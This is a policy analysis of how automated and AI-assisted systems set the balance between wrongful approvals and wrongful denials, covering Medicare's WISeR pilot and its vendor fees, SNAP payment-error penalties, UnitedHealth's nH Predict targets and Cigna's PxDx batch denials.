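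Citron proposed that agencies automate only policies that have been through rulemaking, and that they set up review boards where the public could comment on a system's design. The practical objection is that rulemaking can take years, so an agency that needed it for every threshold change might keep using a threshold it knew was wrong. In *Regulating by Robot* (2017), Cary Coglianese and David Lehr offered a more basic reply. They argued that existing administrative law can accommodate machine learning, partly because officials still have to specify the objective an algorithm pursues. That is reassuring only if officials consider the consequences of each kind of error when they set the objective, rather than simply asking for the most accurate model.

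### The vendor and the claimants

A vendor can measure how many errors of each kind its system makes at each threshold, and it may have results from many deployers. It also knows when an update has shifted the scores so that the same threshold gives different results. Many public agencies have nobody on staff who could check any of this. If a client set the threshold and never revisited it, the balance of errors could change with each update.

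Vendors often end up deciding how bad each kind of error is, although error rates alone cannot settle that. Deirdre Mulligan and Kenneth Bamberger (2019) explained why in *Procurement as Policy*. Agencies usually buy machine learning systems through a purchasing process that concentrates on matters such as price and fair competition. Officials then treat a system's design as a product feature, even where it settles a policy question. Mulligan and Bamberger argued that agencies should deliberate over such designs with expert help and public participation, and should prefer systems whose assumptions staff can see and contest.

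Coglianese and Erik Lampmann (2021), in *Contracting for Algorithmic Accountability*, saw the purchase as an opportunity, because a contract can oblige a vendor to disclose information it might otherwise withhold as a trade secret. The two positions are compatible, but a contract helps only if the agency knows what to ask for. Nevada's accuracy requirement for its unemployment appeals tool, for example, sets no separate limit on false denials.

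Claimants suffer the harm of wrongful denials and know things about it that claims records don't contain, such as what it is like to wait a month for a pain injection. A government can consult them directly, as Amsterdam did when it showed a welfare-fraud model to a council that included benefit recipients. Members of a health plan also pay its premiums, and taxpayers may need a benefit one day, which weakens the common objection that claimants would approve everything because someone else pays. A panel drawn from all members of a plan, and consulted before any of them fell ill, would have reason to care about both kinds of error.

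It is harder to say who speaks for claimants in practice. Patients rarely organise around a particular procedure, so much of the lobbying for easier approval comes from the doctors and manufacturers who earn money from the procedure. They may well be right about how wrongful denials harm patients, but they are poor judges of how many unnecessary procedures a programme should accept.

The best arrangement probably divides the work. The vendor can report the errors at each threshold, the deployer can estimate its own losses, and claimants can describe theirs. A body that answers to the public should then decide how to weigh these losses against each other, at least for public programmes, and publish what it decides.

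### WISeR, a test in six states

In January 2026 Medicare began the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model (WISeR), an experiment that gave vendors an unusually large part in these decisions. It introduced prior authorization for selected services in traditional Medicare in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. CMS assigned one technology company to each state and invited the companies to use AI. The experiment is due to run until the end of 2031.

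The services include steroid injections into the spine, implanted nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for chronic wounds. CMS chose them because it considers them prone to fraud or overuse. KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* (2026) found that about 207,500 people in the six states received at least one of them in 2024.

A doctor can ask the vendor for approval before treating the patient, and the vendor should normally answer within three days. If the doctor goes ahead without asking, Medicare's regional claims contractor holds the bill until the vendor has reviewed it. In both cases the contractor formally pays or refuses the claim, but it has to follow the vendor's decision.

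Congress was only indirectly involved. In *Medicare Program; Implementation of Prior Authorization for Select Services* (2025), the notice that launched WISeR, CMS relied on a general power to test new ways of paying for care that reduce spending while preserving or improving quality. It also used that power to waive provisions that might have restricted prior authorization or limited who could perform it. According to *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a legal decision by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, CMS described the vendors' pay as replacing the traditional approach to acquisitions. The programme therefore began without the public rulemaking that Citron wanted and outside the ordinary purchasing process that Mulligan and Bamberger criticised.

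CMS kept control of the coverage criteria, which WISeR does not change. The vendor judges whether a patient's file satisfies them, and that judgment depends on a threshold for how much proof is enough. To show that a patient "failed to respond to other treatment," one reviewer might accept a single doctor's note while another might expect a year of records.

CMS did let the vendors adjust one explicit number, the approval rate at which doctors become exempt from review. CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) sets it at 90 percent for doctors who have made at least ten requests. Vendors may make the rule more lenient by lowering this threshold, but they may not raise it. Exempting a doctor could leave a vendor better or worse off financially, because it saves the cost of reviews but gives up any fees from denying that doctor's requests.

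### How vendors are paid

Vendors earn fees only from denials, which the programme calls non-affirmations when they come before treatment. For each denial, CMS takes the average amount Medicare recently paid in the state for a visit that includes the service, excluding the patient's share. It reduces this by the percentage of claims for the service that its contractors refused as medically unnecessary in 2025, because Medicare was already saving that money. The vendor receives 25 percent of the remainder, adjusted for its quality score.

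The table works through a hypothetical service that costs Medicare $10,000, where contractors already refused 10 percent of claims.

| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Average Medicare payment | $10,000 |
| After the 10 percent reduction | $9,000 |
| Vendor's 25 percent share | $2,250 |
| Fee with a quality score of 85 or more | $2,250 |
| Fee with a score from 60 to 84 | $2,137.50 |
| Fee with a score below 60 | $2,025 |
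| Fee for approving the request | $0 |

If the patient has already had the treatment, CMS uses the amount it would have paid on the actual claim instead of an average. The percentage is the same for every service, so a vendor earns more by denying expensive care than cheap care. A nerve stimulator service cost Medicare an average of $17,200 in 2024, according to KFF.

A doctor may resubmit a denied request as often as necessary, and if the vendor approves a resubmission made within 120 days, it earns no fee for the original denial. CMS therefore waits at least 120 days after each quarter ends before it settles the account, though it may advance vendors half of their expected fees before then and correct the amount later. A successful appeal also cancels the fee, and if CMS has already paid it, the agency takes the money back, usually out of later fees. But no one can appeal until the treatment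 has been provided and the claim refused.

The guide treats a request made after the 120-day limit as a new one, so a vendor would apparently keep its fee for denying a treatment in January even if it approved the same treatment for the same patient in June. The vendor also keeps the fee if the patient gives up.

Losing a fee in this way is a weak deterrent. A vendor whose denial is reversed earns nothing, but it would also have earned nothing by approving the request, so it loses only the cost of further reviews. If half of all wrongful denials of the $10,000 service are eventually reversed, the vendor can expect to earn an average of $1,125 from each wrongful denial, less the cost of those reviews. By the reasoning behind the cost formula, its fees alone would give it a reason to deny even a claim that was very likely to be valid.

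The quality score is meant to correct for this, but the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2026), a digital rights group, concluded that poor scores reduce payments by only 5 to 10 percent. It based this on the vendors' reporting guide, which was among about 1,000 pages of WISeR records it received and published after suing CMS in March. A vendor that fell from the top band to the bottom would break even if the number of its denials that survived rose by about 11 percent, and would earn more than before if the number rose further.

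CMS sees the fee as one part of a system that discourages wrongful denials. According to CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*, a human clinician must review every denial, vendors bear the cost of unlimited resubmissions, and they can earn only one fee per patient however many times a doctor resubmits. CMS also audits vendors' decisions. Its *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* lists stronger penalties than a lower score, including withholding payment and removing a vendor from the programme. Removal would cost a vendor far more than a tenth of its fees, so whether the system discourages wrongful denials depends largely on how carefully CMS audits and whether it acts on the results. In a June 2026 letter published by the Office of Rep. DelBene (2026), House members asked when CMS would release its first audit and what level of performance would lead it to remove a vendor.

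CMS also argues that an unnecessary operation can cause pain, bleeding or infection, whereas in many programmes a false approval costs only money. That harm supports a stricter threshold for operations than the same insurer would need for a walker, but it does not support paying the reviewer for each denial. CMS pays Medicare's regional contractors, which also review claims, according to what the reviews cost.

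### The first months

Many of the early failures were administrative. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* describes letters in which CMS confronted four of the six vendors between January and March. Genzeon, in New Jersey, had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days. Zyter, in Arizona, had sent no decision letters at all, and Innovaccer, in Ohio, missed an extended deadline for its online portal. Genzeon took responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes. Zyter blamed the short time it had to start and said the problems had not affected its clinical reviews.

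The records EFF obtained also show one request that had gone unanswered for 83 days. In survey responses about Innovaccer, medical staff described patients in tears over delayed treatment for pain, but because the respondents chose to take part, their complaints cannot show how common such cases were. According to PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*, some doctors in Arizona obtained approval and were then refused payment because the tracking number they needed had not yet arrived, a problem that no choice of threshold would have prevented.

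Two vendors together denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one vendor, Virtix in Washington state, denied more than it approved. CMS wrote to Virtix in March about "denial patterns that raise questions" over whether it was following the programme's guidance. Health Care Uncovered's *CMS Slaps Its Own A.I. Contractor in Controversial WISeR Program* reports that CMS later ordered the company to produce a corrective plan, although CMS gave missed deadlines as the reason.

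In Texas, the vendor Cohere Health approved about 62 percent of requests at first and 84 percent after a physician's review. Medicare Advantage insurers approved more than 92 percent of requests, at least in part, in 2024. Cohere's chief medical officer said approvals should rise as doctors learned what documents to send. The head of the CMS office that runs WISeR said he had expected some difference from Medicare Advantage early on.

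Both explanations are plausible. A vendor may refuse a request because of a technical error, so some early denials probably concerned paperwork more than medicine. CMS also picked these services because it thought doctors overused them, so a larger share of requests may have deserved refusal. But refusing a patient who qualifies because a document is missing is still a false denial, and the vendor collects its fee unless someone resubmits or appeals successfully. The published figures do not show how many denials were wrong.

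Innovaccer had planned to make the opposite error. About a month before the launch, it told CMS that its software was incomplete and not fully tested, and that it would approve every request until the system was ready. It wrote that because CMS would not postpone the start, "auto-affirming is the only path available". That policy sets the threshold for approval at zero, which produces no false denials and every possible false approval. Ohio and Washington were in the same national programme, but the balance Innovaccer planned for Ohio was very different from the one the other vendor produced in practice in Washington. Some variation would arise anyway because coverage rules for skin substitutes differ between regions, but a patient's chances of approval should not depend on whether her state's vendor has finished its software.

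There is also some evidence that WISeR reduced use of the services it targeted. *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) summarises a study by Neprash and Barnett in the medical journal *JAMA* that compared health records from the six states and other states. Relative to the other states, spinal steroid injections fell by about 15 percent over the first six months, and the other targeted services fell by about 20 percent. Services that CMS had planned to include but left out showed no significant change, which makes it more likely that the programme caused the drop.

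The effect faded in the second quarter, and the researchers could not tell whether the patients who went without treatment would have benefited from it. Some of the decline may have come from doctors who decided that a request was not worth the trouble. Their untreated patients would not be counted as denials, and the vendor would earn no fee from them.

The money at stake may also be smaller than the spending on these services suggests. Skin substitutes made up 83 percent of that spending in 2024, mostly because their prices had risen sharply. In January 2026 CMS introduced a nationwide fixed rate that it expected to cut Medicare's spending on them by nearly 90 percent. KFF expected the fixed rate to save far more than WISeR would, and the rate did not require anyone to judge an individual patient's claim.

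### The repeal vote

Congress got a chance to intervene because of a dispute over whether the notice that created WISeR was a rule or guidance. Under the Congressional Review Act, a federal agency must send each new rule to both houses of Congress and to GAO before the rule takes effect. Congress can then cancel the rule through a special procedure that can't be filibustered in the Senate, so a simple majority is enough. The health department had not sent the WISeR notice to Congress because it regarded the notice as guidance. In December 2025, four Democratic senators asked GAO to decide whether the notice was a rule.

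GAO concluded in May 2026 that it was. The law exempts procedural rules that do not substantially affect the rights or obligations of people outside the agency, and the department argued that WISeR changed no coverage requirement. GAO answered that changing who makes the decisions could affect outcomes even if the criteria stayed the same. It relied on a 1982 case in which the department had required home health agencies to use contractors for their Medicare payments, ending their option to deal with the department directly. A federal appeals court held that this substantially affected the home health agencies' rights.

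WISeR similarly moved decisions from the regional contractors to the vendors. GAO added that the vendors would use new technology and earn money by reducing payments, both of which could change the results. It also rejected the department's description of the programme as voluntary, because doctors in the six states could choose only between review before treatment and review afterwards. GAO did not find that vendors had wrongly denied anyone. It said the effects were still unclear and that the law required it to consider what the rule could do.

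Democrats introduced resolutions to repeal WISeR within days. *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot* (Olsen, 2026) reported that the Senate voted 50 to 46, along party lines, against taking up its resolution on July 16. The House had taken no action on its version by late July, according to WEDI (2026), a health technology association. Repeal would also have needed the president's signature or enough votes in Congress to override his veto.

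The episode shows a limit on the legislature's claim to set the balance. A resolution under the Congressional Review Act can only cancel a rule, so senators could not use it to raise the penalty for poor accuracy or change how vendors are paid. They also had little information. The House members who wrote to CMS in June said the agency had released no comprehensive data. They asked for the numbers of approvals and denials in each state and the shares of denials that doctors appealed and overturned.

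Opposition sometimes crossed party lines. In June the Republican-led House Appropriations Committee approved a spending bill that would have barred federal money for WISeR, as it had tried to do the previous year. The bill stalled, and Congress passed a temporary spending law that left the programme running. That law expires on December 11, 2026, and Democrats take control of both chambers on January 3. CMS has said it may add more companies, regions and services. A planning document from June 2025, among the records released to EFF, lists cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulances as possible additions.

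## Performance targets that count only one kind of error

Congress has far more say over food aid than it had over WISeR, but no statute sets how sure a state must be before it approves a household. Congress has instead set a target for payment errors and tied money to it. Such a target changes how much each kind of error costs the agency, so it can move the threshold for approval without anyone announcing a new one.

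The federal government has always paid the full cost of food-aid benefits, but the budget law that President Trump signed in July 2025 ends that. From October 2027, most states will have to pay up to 15 percent of the cost of their residents' benefits, depending on the state's payment error rate.

### What the payment error rate counts

States draw a random sample of households that receive food aid and recheck each case more thoroughly than the original caseworker could. Federal officials then re-examine about a third of the sample. The reviewers look for payments to ineligible households and for overpayments and underpayments to eligible ones. The error rate is the sum of all three divided by the benefits paid.

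FRAC (2026), an anti-hunger advocacy group, gives the example of a state that issues $10 million in a month. It pays $200,000 to ineligible households, overpays others by $300,000 and underpays others by $100,000. Underpayments are added to overpayments, not subtracted from them, so the errors total $600,000, or 6 percent of the amount issued.

Reviewers ignore a discrepancy of $58 a month or less if the household is eligible. But since 2022 they have counted some paperwork faults even when the household received the right amount. One of FRAC's examples is a landlord's form without a phone number.

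The US Department of Agriculture (USDA), which oversees the programme, put the national rate at 10.62 percent for the fiscal year that ended in September 2025 and valued the errors at $10.1 billion (USDA, 2026). *New Data Underscore SNAP Cost Shift's Harm to Low-Income Families* attributes 9.28 percentage points to overpayments, including payments to ineligible households, and 1.33 to underpayments (Bergh and Rosenbaum, 2026). Bergh and Rosenbaum work for the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (CBPP), a research organisation that wants the cost sharing repealed. They add that most overpayments went to households that qualified but received too much, so the rate is only partly a measure of false approvals.

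False denials are missing from the rate because the sample contains only households that receive benefits.

The table shows the new law's bands and where the states stood in 2025, according to Brookings' *SNAP payment error rates by state, FY 2003–25* (2026).

| Payment error rate | State's share of benefit costs | States in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 6% | 0% | 9 |
| 6% to below 8% | 5% | 6 |
| 8% to below 10% | 10% | 16 |
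| 10% to below 13.33% | 15% | 13 |
| 13.33% or more | 0% at first, later 15% | 6 and Washington, D.C. |

For the first year of cost sharing, a state may choose to use its 2025 or 2026 rate. After that, its share depends on its rate from three years earlier. The exemption for the worst performers expires by October 2029, but until then a state can lose it by improving. New Jersey lost it by cutting its rate from 14.33 percent in 2024 to 6.86 percent in 2025. Bergh and Rosenbaum estimate that the state may owe about $100 million in the first year.

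### How the target moves the threshold

Suppose the state in FRAC's example demands more paperwork and, as a result, wrongly refuses eligible households that had accounted for $1 million of its benefits and $150,000 of its errors.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits paid | $10,000,000 | $9,000,000 |
| Errors counted | $600,000 | $450,000 |
| Payment error rate | 6% | 5% |
| State's share of benefit costs | 5% | 0% |

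The state's staff are no better at calculating benefits for the remaining households. But the state no longer has to pay 5 percent of the cost, which would have been $500,000 on $10 million.

The rate fell because errors made up 15 percent of the refused households' benefits, well above the state's average. If the same households had accounted for only $30,000 of the errors, refusing them would have raised the rate to 6.3 percent. *Paying for Payment Errors* (Corinth, 2026) states the general rule that adding a household lowers the rate if its expected error, as a share of its benefit, is below the state's current rate. Removing a household lowers the rate only if that share is above the current rate.

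The target therefore does not reward every refusal. Approving a retired person on a fixed pension improves the state's figures, because staff can easily establish what she is owed. Corinth suggests that states might even seek out very poor households that clearly qualify for large benefits. The households at risk of refusal are those whose eligibility is hard to verify, such as families with irregular wages or with members who move in and out.

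Corinth's rule also implies a threshold. Let p be the probability that an applicant qualifies, and assume that the state would pay the right amount if she does. If she does not qualify, the whole payment is an error, so her expected error share is 1 − p. With a current error rate of R, approving her lowers the rate only if

1 − p < R, or p > 1 − R.

At an error rate of 6 percent, the threshold is 0.94. Under the cost formula, a state using that threshold would treat a false denial as about one-sixteenth as bad as a false approval. The threshold gets stricter as the error rate falls, reaching 0.97 at 3 percent.

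No state could openly adopt such a rule, because households that qualify have a legal right to the benefit. But a state can get much the same effect by asking for more proof and refusing applicants who do not supply it.

For households already on the programme, however, the formula slightly favours overpaying over underpaying. Corinth gives the example of a household that should receive $300. If the state overpays it by $100, the error rate is 100/400, or 25 percent. If the state underpays it by $100, the rate is 100/200, or 50 percent. The rates differ because the formula divides by what the state paid, and Corinth points out that dividing by what households were owed would remove the difference. Congress may not have noticed this, since the formula is older than the cost sharing.

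Sampling error adds to the pressure. Bauer and Schanzenbach (2026), in *The SNAP state cost-shift policy leaves the program’s existence to chance*, calculated that the typical margin of error is about 2.2 percentage points either way, while the middle bands are only 2 points wide. Using 2023 figures, they found that sampling luck alone gave California about a 52 percent chance of owing nothing and a 48 percent chance of owing 15 percent. An older penalty system, still in force, allows for this by using the low end of each state's range. The new cost sharing uses the best estimate, so a state would have to aim for an error rate well below 6 percent to be reasonably safe.

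### The separate measure of false denials

USDA does measure wrongful refusals, using the case and procedural error rate. Reviewers sample cases in which a state denied, suspended or ended benefits and check whether the state acted properly. USDA's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* (2025) put the national rate for 2024 at 43.81 percent. State rates ranged from 7.07 percent in South Dakota to 82.30 percent in Georgia.

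These figures are very high, but they do not give the false-denial rate. They are shares of refusals and closures, not of eligible households, and they include procedural faults, such as a defective notice, which can occur even when the household did not qualify. In a second article, FRAC (2026) misreads a rate above 50 percent as meaning that a state wrongly refused or cut off more than half of its eligible applicants and participants. On that reading, a state with a rate of 82 percent would have turned away most of its eligible residents and would have very few participants left.

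In another respect the measure is too lenient. If an applicant cannot reach a caseworker for the required interview, reviewers count the denial for not completing it as proper. That could leave out many people. CBPP's *Procedural Hurdles Deny Many Households in Need of SNAP Food Assistance* reports that states deny one in three applicants for not completing the process rather than for being ineligible. Some of them would not have qualified, but neither error rate would show how many would have.

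USDA paid bonuses to states that performed well, including on wrongful denials, until Congress ended the bonuses in 2018. A state whose wrongful denial rate is above the national average must still write a plan to correct it, but it faces no penalty comparable to the new cost sharing. FRAC points out that a state that refused every applicant would have a payment error rate of zero.

FRAC expected the 2025 figures on wrongful denials by the end of June 2026. USDA did not mention them when it announced the payment error rates that month. The 2024 figures predate the law, so they can't show whether wrongful denials have become more common since it passed.

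### What has happened to caseloads

SNAP participation fell by 5.7 million people, or nearly 14 percent, between July 2025 and August 2026, according to CBPP's latest count, reported by Blake (2026) in *SNAP tracker map shows states where most people lost food assistance*. That left 35.9 million participants, the lowest number in 17 years. PBS News' *Enrollment in SNAP grocery aid is dropping faster than expected* (2026) described the decline as far steeper than the government had estimated.

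A reduced need for food aid does not seem to explain the decline in caseloads. Unemployment stayed at around 4 percent, according to CBPP, cited in Castro (2026), *Millions of children lose SNAP benefits as Medicaid changes loom*. Caseloads were already falling gradually before the law, so the earlier trend may explain part of the decline, but the decline sped up in October 2025.

But the same law also changed who qualifies. It extended work requirements to adults up to 64 and to parents whose children are 14 or older, and it ended eligibility for some refugees and asylum seekers. People who lost benefits under those provisions may have suffered hardship, but they were not wrongly denied if the state applied the new rules correctly. States also had to make these changes with little guidance, in a year when a 43-day government shutdown disrupted benefits.

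CBPP thinks that states' efforts to limit their costs account for part of the decline. CBPP's *Congress Must Delay SNAP Cost Shift to Stanch SNAP Participation Losses* argues that losses beyond the official forecast must include many people whom the law did not aim to remove, such as children, older people and people with disabilities. This is suggestive, but the forecast could have underestimated the effect of the new eligibility rules. The Trump administration has disputed the critics' account of the decline.

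Corinth tested whether the penalty was driving the decline in caseloads. States with error rates between 6 and 13.33 percent stood to gain most from lowering them in 2026, because that year's rate could affect their bills for two years. States below 6 percent had less at stake, and states above 13.33 percent had a reason not to lower their rates. If the penalty were driving the decline, caseloads should have fallen most in the middle group.

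| Payment error rate in 2024 | Average change in caseload, June 2025 to April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Below 6% | −7.0% |
| 6% to 13.33% | −10.3% |
| 6% to 13.33%, without Arizona | −9.0% |
| Above 13.33% | −7.2% |

The middle group lost more, but the difference was not statistically significant, and it disappeared when Corinth gave larger states more weight. This is good evidence against the simplest version of the critics' argument. But as Corinth acknowledges, it cannot rule out that all states responded similarly. States did not yet know their 2025 rates, and every state will face cost sharing eventually, so even those with an exemption had reason to start tightening early. Georgia's rate was above 13.33 percent in both 2024 and 2025, yet the state now makes most households prove their eligibility twice as often.

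Arizona is the clearest example of how a target can lead to false denials. Its error rate was 10.80 percent in 2025, and it set a goal of getting below 6 percent in 2026. Corinth calculates that meeting the goal could save the state about $600 million over two years. According to Bergh and Rosenbaum, Arizona required applicants to document who lived with them even when it had no reason to doubt their word. Some applicants said staff had told them to get a signed statement from someone who could confirm they lived alone.

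The state had also laid off hundreds of eligibility workers, and people who had all their papers could not get through by phone for an interview. The number of recipients fell by more than half in ten months. Arizona has since limited the household rule to questionable cases, and by October 2026 the number of recipients was 43 percent below its July 2025 level. The goal, the layoffs and the new federal rules came within months of each other, so nobody can say how much of the decline each one caused.

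### The case for the penalty

Supporters of the penalty argue that states had only limited reason to invest in getting benefits right when they paid nothing towards them. *SNAP’s New Cost Share Requirement Is a Blunt, But Necessary Tool* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, where Corinth also works, notes that the error rate averaged 6.6 percent from 2017 to 2019, before the pandemic, so a target of 6 percent is not absurd. At current error rates, states would owe about $11 billion a year, which is enough to make governors take the problem seriously. John Boozman, the Republican who chairs the Senate Agriculture Committee, defended the reforms as a way to hold states accountable for mismanagement.

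Claimants would also gain from better accuracy. Households usually have to repay an overpayment even if they did nothing wrong, and state agencies were responsible for more than half of the overpaid dollars in 2023.

These are good reasons to penalise payment errors, but they don't justify leaving false denials out of the calculation. A state that had to pay for both would still want to prevent overpayments.

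### What states automated

The American Public Human Services Association (APHSA), which represents state agencies, and the Urban Institute surveyed those agencies in May and June 2026, and 39 states replied. APHSA's *State Strategies to Improve SNAP Payment Accuracy* reports that 32 of the 39 were using or considering AI or automation to reduce payment errors. Sixteen already had tools that flag high-risk cases for extra review, and in answer to a separate question, 21 reported using predictive analytics to find such cases. The National Governors Association had earlier advised states to consider AI and automation to reduce human error.

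"High-risk" here means likely to contain a payment error, which is different from likely to be ineligible. The obvious training data are the cases reviewers have already rechecked, all of which come from households on the programme. A model trained on them would have no examples of eligible families that the state had turned away. It would probably give high risk scores to people with irregular wages, because their benefits are hard to calculate, even if nearly all of them qualify.

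Whether a flag harms anyone depends on what happens next. A caseworker might look up the wage records herself and discover that the state has been paying the family too little. Or she might send the family a request for documents and close the case when the deadline passes. Either outcome could lower the payment error rate. The survey results do not show how often flagged households lost their benefits.

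Other answers suggest that the second outcome is a real risk. Twenty states had reduced or planned to reduce their reliance on applicants' own statements, and 15 said they were paying less attention to issuing benefits on time. An official of the association, quoted in U.S. Digital Response's *What state leaders heard about reducing SNAP payment error rates*, said that the tension between accuracy and access was old, but that tying money to the error rate had made it harder to manage.

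### An insurer's target for nursing stays

Private insurers can set targets too, with less public scrutiny. The health news outlet STAT reported that UnitedHealth managers had told clinical staff to keep patients' rehabilitation stays within 1 percent of the length projected by an algorithm, nH Predict. Hilton (2025) repeats this in *Minnesota judge*, an article on a lawsuit over the algorithm. UnitedHealth replied that staff use the tool to plan care and that only medical directors decide coverage, using Medicare's criteria.

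For a projected stay of 16.6 days, like the one in the 2019 case described earlier, one percent is about four hours. Staff could hardly depart from the projection if the goal applied to each patient, but if it applied to an average across many patients, they could offset one person's longer stay with another's shorter one.

Such a goal probably favors shorter stays in practice, even though a stay can miss it by being either too short or too long. An insurer can stop paying for a patient who is still recovering, but it cannot make a recovered patient stay in the facility. Suppose the algorithm projects 17 days for two patients, but one needs 12 days and the other 22. The first will go home after 12 days regardless of the goal, so staff can move closer to it only by ending the second patient's cover five days too soon.

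If STAT's account is accurate, managers judged staff by how closely they kept to a prediction. The account does not show how often staff met the goal, or how many of the patients who lost coverage still qualified for it. The goal would be harmless if the projections matched what patients needed, but it would be remarkable for them to be that accurate for almost every patient.

The 2024 Senate investigation, which examined results rather than targets, found that UnitedHealthcare denied 10.9 percent of prior authorization requests for post-acute care in 2020, 16.3 percent in 2021 and 22.7 percent in 2022, while the company was automating parts of its review. The Senate staff wrote that denials "accelerated significantly" after naviHealth began to manage this care, especially for skilled nursing facilities.

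This rise in the denial rate could include both correct and wrongful denials. If every additional denial was correct and the mix of requests stayed the same, UnitedHealthcare must have wrongly approved about 12 of every 100 requests in 2020. That is possible, but it would mean doctors had ordered a lot of unnecessary nursing care. The mix may also have changed, because the pandemic made 2020 an unusual year for hospitals and nursing homes.

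The figures also cannot isolate the software's effect, because a new contractor, new staff instructions and new tools arrived at about the same time. To separate their effects, an investigator would need to compare similar requests that went through the old and new processes in the same months, and have independent clinicians judge both the approvals and the denials.

### A target that counts both errors

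The most direct fix for food aid would be to count wrongly refused benefits as errors. In the earlier example, suppose the refused households had been overpaid by $150,000 and were really owed $850,000. The errors would be $450,000 plus $850,000, or 13 percent of the $9.85 million that the state paid or should have paid to these two groups. Refusing those households would more than double the state's error rate instead of lowering it to 5 percent.

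To estimate that figure, reviewers would have to sample every kind of refusal, including those for a missed interview or document, and find out whether the household in fact qualified. This would cost more than checking whether the caseworker followed procedure, because applicants who have given up may not answer the phone. Bauer and Schanzenbach estimate that the existing reviews cost about $100 million a year, roughly a tenth of a percent of the benefits, so a larger sample seems affordable.

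Someone would also have to decide how much a wrongly refused dollar should count. Counting it the same as a wrongly paid dollar lowers the implied threshold from 0.94 to about 0.5, and counting it four times as much lowers the threshold to about 0.2. Congress could write that weight into the law, where voters could see and debate it.

A second goal would probably achieve little if no money depended on it. The New Mexico Health Care Authority's *SNAP Performance Report* sets goals of 6 percent for payment errors, 1 percent for wrongful denials and 95 percent for decisions made on time. The state's payment error rate was 16.81 percent in 2025, and its wrongful denial rate was 53.56 percent in 2024. WISeR's quality scores have a similar weakness, since they change a vendor's fee by at most a tenth.

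The timeliness goal is still worth copying, because without it a state could avoid both kinds of error by leaving doubtful cases undecided. A target should also allow for sampling error, as the older food-aid penalties do. The amount a state owes should rise gradually with its error rate, so that a tenth of a percentage point does not cost it millions of dollars.

An insurer's version could drop the algorithm's projection. Clinicians who had not seen the projection would review a sample of finished stays and count both the days the insurer paid for after the patient stopped qualifying and the days it refused to pay for while the patient still qualified.

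## Putting a human reviewer between the system and a denial

CMS, UnitedHealthcare and Nevada's employment agency all answer worries about wrongful denials by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. How much that protects claimants depends on which cases reach the reviewer and how easily she can disagree with the software.

### Three ways to divide the work

A deployer can let software approve cases but leave every denial to a person, as UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS say they do. Approve-only software speeds up easy cases, and it prevents false denials as long as the reviewers read the files properly. It doesn't prevent false approvals, because nobody reviews the cases it approves. An insurer worried about false approvals will set a high threshold for automatic approval, which sends more eligible patients to the slower human review.

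In a recommend-and-sign design, the software proposes an approval or a denial and a person confirms it. Nevada designed its tool for unemployment appeals this way. The person can correct either kind of error, but only by disagreeing with the software. If the person rarely disagrees, the balance between wrongful denials and wrongful approvals stays close to what the software produced.

In the cheapest design, software makes the decisions and people review only appeals. This corrects a wrongful denial only if the claimant appeals, and it does not correct wrongful approvals.

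A deployer may describe its process as one of these and run it as another. Bair points out that software that flags a file as incomplete before a clinician opens it can become the real gatekeeper, although nobody would call it a tool for denying claims.

### How many wrong denials a reviewer catches

Suppose software proposes 1,000 denials and 200 of them are wrong. A reviewer who catches 30 percent of those errors prevents 60 wrongful denials and signs the other 140.

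The 30 percent could arise if a careful reading catches 60 percent of wrong denials and the reviewer has time to read half the files, signing the rest unread. In this example, a careful reading takes ten minutes and misses some mistakes because they are hard to see from the file. The table shows what happens if she has more or less time.

| Time for 1,000 cases | Average per case | Files read | Wrong denials caught | False denials left |
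|---|---|---|---|---|
| 167 hours | 10 minutes | 1,000 | 120 | 80 |
| 83 hours | 5 minutes | 500 | 60 | 140 |
| 40 hours | 2.4 minutes | 240 | 29 | 171 |
| 8 hours | 29 seconds | 48 | 6 | 194 |
| 20 minutes | 1.2 seconds | 2 | 0 | 200 |

A quota of 25 cases an hour has the same effect as the 40-hour limit. Real reviewers might skim every file instead of skipping most of them, and catch some obvious mistakes, so the middle rows are probably too pessimistic. In the last row, reviewers have no time to skim anything.

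A manager can also limit the reviewer without changing her hours. If the reviewer may overturn at most 3 percent of the software's recommendations, she can correct no more than 30 false denials, and at least 170 will remain even if her judgment is perfect.

A reviewer can catch many more wrongful denials if the files are well chosen. If the software's probabilities can be used to pick out the 240 most doubtful cases, and those contain half of the wrongful denials, a reviewer with 40 hours catches 60 of them instead of 29.

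Reviewers also reverse some correct denials. If the reviewer who corrects 60 false denials also reverses 5 percent of the 800 correct ones, she creates 40 false approvals. At the costs used earlier, $10,000 for a false approval and $40,000 for a false denial, her work prevents $2.4 million of harm at a cost of $400,000, plus her pay. An insurer that counts only the $1,000 it loses on each false denial saves $60,000 and loses $400,000, so it has a financial reason to keep the review quick, even if the law requires a review.

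### Cigna's PxDx process

The 1.2 seconds in the table comes from a real process at the health insurer Cigna called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, reported on it with The Capitol Forum. For certain tests and treatments, Cigna kept a list of the diagnoses it thought justified each one. When a doctor sent in a bill, software compared the diagnosis code with the list. If the code was on the list, Cigna paid automatically. Otherwise, the claim went to one of Cigna's own doctors for denial.

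Former employees said that Cigna's doctors signed denials in batches without opening patients' files. One said it took ten seconds to sign 50. According to internal records, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor denied 121,000. At ten minutes per claim, the same work would have taken about 150 doctors working full time. Cigna also sent its doctors a monthly scorecard of how many cases they had handled.

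Signing denials in batches mattered because a proper review is expensive. Former executives said an ordinary denial cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay many small claims. In 2014 it considered adding a nerve test to the list. It expected to refuse about 17,800 claims a year that it had been paying, and to save $2.4 million, or about $135 per claim. If each refusal had needed even $200 of staff time, the reviews would have cost $3.6 million and Cigna would have done better to keep paying. Batch signing made the denials worthwhile, and Cigna added the test.

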